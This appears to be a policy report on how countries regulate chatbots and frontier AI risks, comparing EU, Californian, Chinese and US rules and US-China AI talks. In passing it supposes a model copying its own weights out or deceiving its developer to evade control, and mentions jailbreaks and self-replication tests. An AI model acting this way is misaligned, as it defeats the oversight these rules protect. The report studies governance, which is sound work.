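A country loses 6 units by leaving the protocol but gains 2 by dropping the safeguard, because it avoids the burden of the safeguard and still benefits from the other nine countries' adoption. If every country reasons this way, none adopts the safeguard and all get 0, although universal adoption would give each 7. A penalty could deter this, but only if the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty exceeds 2 units. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 10 units.

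A network that stops following an internet protocol loses its connections at once, so violations are easy to detect. A skipped safety test is harder to detect, because the developer can still release a model that appears to work perfectly. Arms control treaties have long faced the same problem with hidden weapons.

The internet's own safeguards fit this pattern. Attackers can flood a victim with data that carries a false return address. Since 2000, engineers have recommended that every network check the return addresses on outgoing data. The check mostly protects other networks, and two decades later many operators still didn't do it. This safeguard is a better and more discouraging precedent for AI safety than the protocols are.

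The example is too pessimistic if a safeguard mainly protects the country that adopts it. If the safeguard lowers the adopter's own risk by 4 units instead of 1, universal adoption gives each country 4 + 9 − 3 = 10. A country that drops out gets only 9, so none gains by cheating. This could be true of some measures against loss of control, since a system that escapes control may do its first damage at home. It is less likely to be true of safeguards against cyberattacks on foreigners, because a government might welcome those attacks.

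Governments can also reward safety testing with market access. If large markets admitted only models that had passed a safety test, a developer that skipped the test would lose customers, much as a network that abandons the internet's protocols loses connections. But the test would have to detect cheating, and the loss of foreign customers would not deter developers with no interest in selling abroad.

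## What happens when a model breaks another country's rules?

A government that objects to a foreign chatbot can order the developer to change it, fine the developer, press app stores to remove the app, or make internet providers block it. The developer can comply, hide particular answers in that country, build a separate version for it, or leave the market. Most disputes since 2023 have ended with fairly modest changes to the service.

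### Orders and fines

On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority (the Garante) temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI cut off Italian users. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered several changes. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that ChatGPT returned at the end of the month with a more visible privacy policy and a form that let people refuse to have their data used in training.

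The threat of losing Italian users changed ChatGPT within a month, but three years of proceedings over a fine produced no payment. In November 2024 the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million, partly because the company had not shown a legal basis for training on personal data. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction. A company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator, and Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base nine months before the fine. *Establish, Then Escape?* disputes the court's reasoning and describes the fine as the only one ever imposed under EU data protection law for the launch of a generative AI service.

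### App stores and network blocks

Orders are less effective against a company that denies the law applies to it. In January 2025 the Garante asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not cover them, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). On 30 January the Garante banned them from processing Italian users' data. D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation* notes that the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in Italy, but that people could still reach the chatbot through its website.

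A network block is meant to cut off access to the website too. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Both acted after people had used Grok to make sexual images of women and children without consent. Internet providers carried out the blocks through the domain name system, by no longer giving users' devices Grok's address. Users got round this by changing their settings or connecting through a private network in another country, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*.

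These leaky blocks still seem to have put pressure on the company. Malaysia restored access in late January after X promised more safeguards. Indonesia restored it at the start of February in return for a written commitment, but warned that it could suspend Grok again (RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026)). The blocks may not have been the only pressure, because the EU had also opened an investigation by then. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect in early December 2026. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of its existing rules.

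### Hiding particular answers

Turkey has mostly acted against individual answers. In July 2025, after a temporary loosening of its filters, Grok posted insults about President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Such insults are a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). On 9 July a court in Ankara ordered 50 posts blocked. X deleted some and hid others only from users in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*.

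In September 2025 another Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, but nobody had enforced it by August 2026. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* also describes four cases between February 2025 and August 2026 in which courts blocked posts about favouritism in public hiring, stock market manipulation, an academic appointment and fake diplomas, though an allegation about a diploma has no obvious connection to national security.

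X could hide these posts because they already existed. In a private conversation, the model writes each answer anew, so the operator has to anticipate unlawful answers with a filter or hidden instructions. These will inevitably block some lawful answers and miss some unlawful ones. The Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır warns that stopping AI systems from answering questions on whole subjects could amount to censorship in advance.

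### Withdrawal by the developer

Sometimes a developer leaves a country even though the state would let it stay. In June 2026 Russia dropped a plan to ban foreign models. Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) reports that models already in use in sensitive sectors could remain until 2032 if their data stayed in Russia. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets's *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (2026), the resulting law, in force since September, instead offers support to Russian developers whose models conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

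Anthropic closed Claude to Russian companies from 12 November, wherever their staff were (Москва 24's *Нейросеть Claude не будет доступна для россиян с 12 ноября* (2026)). CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports that up to 90% of Russian accounts had lost access by 1 December, a rough industry estimate based partly on social media and a survey of paying users. It also reports that interest in Chinese models is growing and that more than half of companies plan to use open models more actively by spring 2027. A withdrawal can therefore move users from a service whose developer can watch for misuse to copies of open models that no developer supervises.

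### National versions

DeepSeek agreed to adapt its chatbot for Italian users to end a dispute with a second Italian regulator, the competition authority. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) calls the result the chatbot's first country-specific version. The authority had accused DeepSeek of not warning users clearly enough that its answers could be false. The company agreed to show warnings and terms in Italian to anyone who connects from Italy or writes in Italian. It also promised to reduce the errors, which Fang Liang of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI remarked is harder to guarantee. The authority could reopen the case and fine DeepSeek up to €10 million if it broke these promises. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed similar cases against Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI, without finding that any of the three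 companies had broken the law.

Other versions change what a model will produce. When the Philippines objected to Grok's images, xAI, Grok's developer, offered to adapt the chatbot to the local market and exclude all pornographic content, according to Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. That would be much stricter than removing images that are illegal almost everywhere.

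OpenAI has a general policy on the matter, published in February 2026 as *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. A national version may differ in language and tone and may include local material, such as the school curriculum in a trial version for Estonian students. The company divides the rules that no country can change into two groups:

| Where the rule applies | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|
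| Every use of its models | No help with severe harms, including weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance |
| | No use for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or to erode participation in civic life |
| | Protection of users' privacy |
| Services that OpenAI itself offers to consumers, such as ChatGPT | Easy access to information that matters for safety |
| | No change to the substance or balance of facts |
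| | A notice in each answer of anything removed or added, with the reason for a removal |

The last rule would let ChatGPT obey many censorship laws, but only if it did so openly. If a country banned discussion of a massacre, ChatGPT could leave the massacre out, but it would have to tell the user that the law required an omission. A government that wanted people to take its official account as the whole truth would not accept this.

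The United Arab Emirates may test the policy. OpenAI is working on a custom ChatGPT with G42, an Abu Dhabi company led by the president's brother, according to a Semafor report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*. One source told Semafor that the country wants the chatbot to take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. A one-sided account of the facts would break OpenAI's own rule if OpenAI offered that version directly to consumers, but the rule might not apply if G42 offered it, because OpenAI limits the rule to its own services. OpenAI is reportedly training an existing model further, so the political changes would be in the weights and could affect other behaviour.

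### Most blocks are not about politics

The table groups the main cases by the objection behind them. The last column is this reference's own judgement.

| Objection | Cases | Could one version satisfy every country? |
|---|---|---|
| Political values | Turkey and Grok | Often only by declining to answer |
| Privacy | Italy and ChatGPT; Italy and DeepSeek | Largely, by following the strictest rules |
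| Sexual images | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Grok | Yes, by refusing to make them |
| False answers | Italy and DeepSeek, Mistral and NOVA AI | Yes, with clear warnings |
| Security | US agencies and DeepSeek; Swedish government offices, ChatGPT and Claude | No, if the objection is to who runs the service |

The two newest cases concern security, and both restrict only what officials can use. Sweden's Government Offices blocked ChatGPT and Claude on work computers on 26 October 2026 and had already blocked DeepSeek. They object to services whose developers have no formal agreement with them, but still allow Microsoft's Copilot (InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026)). The same month, the United States barred its civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products. Chinese ministries accused Washington of stretching the idea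 of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

Turkey's dispute is the only one in this table that is mainly about political values. Such conflicts are more common than the table suggests, because developers don't break the rules of markets they never enter. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and China's filtering system blocks it, so the widest disagreement over values has produced no order or fine.

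### Do developers' fixed rules amount to a shared standard?

OpenAI's fixed rules partly serve as a shared safety standard. If the company keeps its promise, people in Estonia and the Emirates will get the same refusal when they ask for help with a nerve agent, although their governments never negotiated a common standard. The company can also negotiate with a government over political content without making that refusal negotiable. This is modest evidence that safety refusals can be separated from rules on political content in practice as well as in the laboratory.

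But the countries have agreed, at most, to use the product. OpenAI decides what its rules mean and can rewrite them, and in October 2026 it reorganised the public document that contains them. The rules don't bind its competitors, so a government or company that dislikes them can choose another model. Publishing the rules also doesn't prove that OpenAI's models follow them.

OpenAI's list of forbidden uses also goes well beyond catastrophic risk. Many governments would accept a ban on help with biological weapons but regard surveillance, or limits on civic participation, as domestic matters. A treaty copied from the list would raise the disputes over values that a narrow standard is supposed to avoid. The rules on weapons could be a useful starting point if several developers adopted the same ones and let outsiders test them.

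### Copies that nobody can block

All these measures depend on someone who runs the service or carries its traffic. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without an outside service or a network connection.

An Italian company that runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own servers need not send any data to China, which can be an advantage for privacy. But the downloaded copy keeps R1's political refusals and lacks the official service's filters. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was much less safe without those filters. A block on the official service can therefore leave a country with only the less safe version. The downloaded copy also lacks the Italian warnings about false answers, because DeepSeek shows them on its own website and app.

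The United States has the same problem on a larger scale. In July 2026, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models, but downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). There was still no general ban in mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Diplomacy was another obstacle. In June, officials had held off putting DeepSeek on a trade blacklist to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

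A joint report released in November by the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warns that the models may behave differently in ways ordinary tests don't detect. The chairmen who wrote the foreword compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying for years after a congressional warning because it was cheap and worked. Models are harder to find and remove than network equipment, because their weights are a file that anyone can copy, rename and build into another product. An agency that has banned DeepSeek could therefore still be using its model without knowing.

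### What a border can contain

Blocking lets countries with conflicting values coexist when the harm a government fears happens inside its borders and a partial block is enough. Turkey can hide an insult to its president from most people in Turkey while everyone else still sees it. A few determined users will find it anyway, but the government still achieves most of what it wanted. This stops working if a government demands removal worldwide, as some courts have done with search results.

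With a catastrophic risk, the attacker and the victims can be in different countries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model has 10 million users, each equally likely to misuse it. Of these, 1 million live in a country that blocks the model, and the block stops 95% of the users there.

- Fall in the number of users inside the country: 950,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 95%
- Fall in the number of possible attackers worldwide: 950,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 9.5%

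A national block that works against forbidden political content is nearly useless against a pathogen, which would cross the border no matter who made it. The actual reduction in risk would probably be even smaller, since would-be attackers have more reason than most people to get around a block. National blocking is no better against loss of control, because a system that people can no longer stop could do damage through networks in many countries.

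A developer that keeps its weights private can still cut off access to a model after release. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic shut off access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration placed export controls on them, according to Masnick (2026). The government acted after learning of a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable. Radio Svoboda's *Китай хоче обмежити доступ до своїх ШІ-моделей із-за кордону* (2026) reported that China was also planning to limit foreign access to its models in July, but such a limit cannot recall weights that are already public. An open-weight model's safeguards have to be in place before release, when usually only the developer and its own government can insist on them, so other countries depend on rules they did not write.

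## Which catastrophic risks do national rules already share?

Countries that depend on each other's safeguards need them to cover the same dangers. The major powers already agree on four, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). These are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. The main European, Chinese and American texts support this claim for every risk except manipulation.

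### Binding duties in Europe and California

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how. Signing the Code is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers who don't sign must show in another way that they meet the same binding duties.

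The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives harm to democratic processes as an example. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment until the risk is acceptable.

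The developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, but it must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and include at least one tier that current models have not reached. After an incident, the deadline for a first report is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 days for other harms.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to any they find. The law prescribes no particular test or pass mark and gives the state no power to block a release.

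SB 53 does define catastrophic risk precisely. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
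- evade the control of its developer or user

Under California's SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. New York's similar RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reports and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

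### Two Chinese frameworks

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 is non-binding guidance. TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published it in September 2025 with the national computer emergency centre. Both bodies answer to the internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the framework. They think China is likely to turn the guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would, since some standards based on the 2024 version took effect within about a year.

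The framework warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and it recommends keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that humans keep the final decision and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. In a commentary reported by China Daily, cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing linked this principle to threats to human survival.

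SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. The GCSP article claims that TC260 also has a special tier for models near 10^26 operations, but SESEC's summary doesn't include that figure.

The other Chinese text is more like a Western company's safety policy. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 for developers to adopt voluntarily. Crossing one of its "yellow lines" calls for more protection and oversight, and crossing a "red line" can stop further development or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, which developers check with published sets of biology questions.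 The framework also covers cyber offence, loss of control and large-scale persuasion. The laboratory tested recent models that month and put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion, but found none beyond a red line.

### Voluntary rules and new bills in Washington

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier models in early December 2026. A June executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a new model before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order focuses on the models most capable of cyberattacks. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that participation is voluntary and that the order gives the government no power to block a launch. In September the White House added an agreement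 with technology companies, which *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

In practice the government seems to demand more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also say the administration in effect already requires approval before release. They don't give the legal basis, but the government has other powers it can use, such as the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

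Three proposals would put such powers into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before each release |
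| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the proposals, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, a bipartisan draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term in early January will have to be reintroduced.

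### The texts compared

The first table compares what the texts ask of developers.

| Text | Legal force | What triggers action | Tests | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | State-of-the-art evaluations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Grade of risk, from one to five | Recommends a national assessment system | Separate guidelines grade incidents by severity |
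| Shanghai–Concordia framework | Voluntary | Yellow and red lines | Recommended before and after release | No legal duty |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Above 10^26 operations; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Developer chooses and publishes its own | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days of government access | None required |
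| US bills, December 2026 | Not law | Varies | Government or independent evaluators | Required in the original FRONTIER bill |

The second shows which risks they cover. It leaves out the bills, whose wording may still change.

| Risk | EU Code | Framework 2.0 | Shanghai–Concordia | SB 53 | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a red line for biology | Yes, if the help is expert-level | Not its focus |
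| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not its focus |
| Large-scale manipulation | Yes | Yes, partly as a threat to social order | Yes | No, apart from some automated fraud | Not its focus |

### The same words for different dangers

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes even the titles of these texts ambiguous. The official English version of the first framework is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), but the lawyer Liza Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, translates the word as "security". CSET's translation of the national testing standard has "Basic Safety Requirements" in its title, whereas Zhang and colleagues call it "Basic Security Requirements". Chinese writers often add a second word to clarify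 the meaning, as in *wangluo anquan* (cybersecurity) or *shuju anquan* (data security), but "AI *anquan*" could mean protecting people from AI, protecting AI from hackers, or both.

In Chinese AI policy, safety (*anquan*) can also mean protecting the social order. China's 2024 framework listed AI's effects on employment, fertility and education as risks because they brought "challenges to stable performance of traditional social order". A chatbot can pass China's *anquan* assessment, which checks its political content, without being tested on pathogens, so negotiators would do better to name the harm they mean.

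"Loss of control" is ambiguous too. In Framework 2.0 it sometimes refers to knowledge about weapons getting into the wrong hands rather than to a system that people can't stop. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing about AI. It distinguishes between a system ceasing to follow its rules or people's wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. SB 53 includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. All these texts would cover a system that resists shutdown by everyone, so the differences matter mostly when people disagree about who should be in charge.

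European and Californian rules differ on cyberattacks. The EU's category of cyber offence covers a model's ability to help a criminal write the software for an attack on a hospital network, even if the criminal then directs the attack personally. SB 53's clause on cyberattacks does not cover this case, because a human is supervising. On cyberattacks, SB 53 only loosely parallels the Chinese framework, although Zhang and colleagues describe the dangers in the two as directly parallel.

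Manipulation is the least settled of the four risks. The EU Code defines it as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. Election interference is one example. SB 53 has no such category, but it would cover theft by deception if a model acted without oversight and caused more than $1 billion in losses. The 2024 Chinese framework warned that AI could spread false news and extremist content, disturb the social order and shape public values through social media bots. The 2025 version keeps the same overall structure.

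Suppose an opposition group uses a model to send a million people personal messages inviting them to a peaceful rally. California's law would not apply. A European regulator would probably treat honest messages as ordinary campaigning, but a Chinese regulator could treat them as a threat to the social order. A shared standard against "large-scale manipulation" could therefore oblige a developer to help suppress dissent, unless the standard defined manipulation in terms of deception and serious harm.

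### Do Chinese developers test for these risks?

Zhang and colleagues see a growing global convergence on "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to particular safeguards if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. They first released their paper in November 2025 and revised it for a conference in June 2026.

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents and reported that Chinese laboratories acknowledged tests for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted them. This finding can't reflect developments since the study.

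China had made some progress by mid-2026. Besides the Shanghai framework, an updated set of Chinese industry commitments from July 2025 includes a pledge to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five companies that had not signed the first version signed this one. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence but has not published the results. A government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese code-writing models and rated two high-risk, partly out of concern that they could help amateurs produce complete attack code.

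Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Chinese companies may run more evaluations in private, but foreign governments can't rely on tests they don't know about.

Western developers have gaps in their safety policies as well. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026 Anthropic, which published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Bengio and colleagues find that the published frameworks vary substantially.

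Zhang and colleagues also cite China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They infer that the authorities take catastrophic AI risks seriously. They may be right, but the plan refers to incidents of AI *anquan*, so officials could also have had data leaks or harmful content in mind.

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. China's national emergency centre warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The stated reason was data security, and the possible harm was far from catastrophic, but this is more concrete evidence because officials acted against an AI system that might not do what its user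 wanted.

### Does a shared list amount to a shared rule?

Governments can agree on a list of risks without agreeing on how dangerous a model must be before anyone acts, or on who must then do what. This objection is serious, as two examples show.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and finds that it gives expert-level help with a pathogen. All four texts apart from the federal order name this risk, but they lead to different results:

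- In the EU, the model is above the threshold, so the developer must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before release.
- In California, the model is below the threshold, so SB 53 requires nothing.
- In China, Framework 2.0 would presumably give the risk a high grade, but it imposes no duty. The Shanghai framework could stop the release if the developer had adopted it.

If a model above both thresholds copied its own weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the EU Code would treat this as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer must report within five days. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The developer would have to report the copying only if the model had deceived the developer to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

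So the objection is right about thresholds and largely right about duties, because only the European and Californian rules create any duties, and California's mostly require developers to keep their own promises.

Nearly all of the texts also include some assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities before release, and most provide for tracking or reporting incidents. They tend to link stronger safeguards to greater danger. Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of such "if-then" commitments, argues that people can accept them without agreeing on whether the danger is close. A government that thinks loss of control is decades away gives up little by agreeing to stop a model that shows signs of it.

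Western rules also differ from one another. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the EU's list is closer to China's than to California's on manipulation.

### The smallest common core

A shared standard based on the EU Code, SB 53 and the two Chinese frameworks could cover only what all four include. The following wording is this report's own:

- Before releasing a frontier model, the developer tests whether it could give expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, carry out a major cyberattack without human direction, or escape the control of the people responsible for it.
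- The developer decides in advance what it will do if the answer is yes.
- The developer tells its own government about any serious incident involving these dangers.

All four texts support the first two points, at least as recommendations. Support for the third is weaker, because the reporting rules differ most and the Shanghai framework creates no legal duty. Manipulation is missing because SB 53 does not cover it as such and the term has different meanings in the other texts. A common threshold and deadline are also missing.

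The core is narrow even for cyberattacks, because it leaves out attacks that a person directs with a model's help, the more familiar danger. Counting the June order as a fifth text would leave only cyberattacks without human direction as a shared risk. That result would reflect the order's limited purpose more than American views on biological weapons, which SB 53 and New York's law both address.

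China could make part of this core binding without a new law. Zhang and colleagues propose that regulators require a frontier safety policy and tests for dangerous capabilities before they approve a public AI service. One precedent is a February 2024 draft of the Chinese testing standard, which told developers to watch for models that could copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The final standard's list of 31 risks includes none of these. Even if the regulator restored them, the tests would apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a company could still publish a model's weights for foreign users without running the tests.

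## What have the United States and China agreed on AI safety?

By 5 December 2026, the United States and China had promised to talk about AI, set up a channel for AI incidents and maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are not shared safety standards, because none of them requires a developer to test a model or add a safeguard. But they show what two governments with conflicting rules on political content have been willing to accept.

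### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI on 15 November 2023, at a summit near San Francisco, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both sides called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (2024). At the meeting, the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

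The delegations had different ideas of what the talks were for. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the American side as a security team, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, that wanted to manage particular risks. China treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. China's supporting agencies included the Cyberspace Administration, which also enforces the rules on what Chinese chatbots may say.

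At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments. This required little new from the United States, which had already made human involvement in such decisions its official policy in 2022. The statement doesn't rule out AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends a response, and neither government can check whether the other complies.

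The official AI talks then lapsed. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them.

### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the leaders had also agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

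American media named three AI topics for the summit, though neither government confirmed them: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. The Wire China, which summarises these reports, adds that both teams showed interest in AI "guardrails".

The summit also created a Board of Trade. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued that the board seemed designed for easy subjects such as farm goods and left AI "outside the room". That was a fair reading in May, but by September the officials who ran the trade talks were also discussing AI.

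### Washington, September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Most of their agenda was economic, but they also discussed AI (China Daily, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* says they discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he didn't explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

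Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. In his talks with Trump on the 24th, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI and said it must stay under human control, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The White House published its list of results late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the passages on AI from both.

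| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two texts otherwise match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated them together. The incident channel was the main new result. The leaders had already agreed to the dialogue in May, and Bessent had called it established on 20 September.

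*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not indicate this. A second White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) states that Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, so the two terms mean the same thing in official American usage.

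Elsewhere, though, "superintelligence" usually means AI that is far more capable than people. If officials in Beijing read "SI incidents" that way, the channel would cover only systems more advanced than most in use today. This ambiguity matters little in a three-sentence announcement, but a binding agreement would need to define the term.

The word "by" has already caused some confusion. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) treated Washington's "next exchange" as the presidents' meeting in November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the "next round" of the dialogue would be in November, which sounds more like a separate session of officials.

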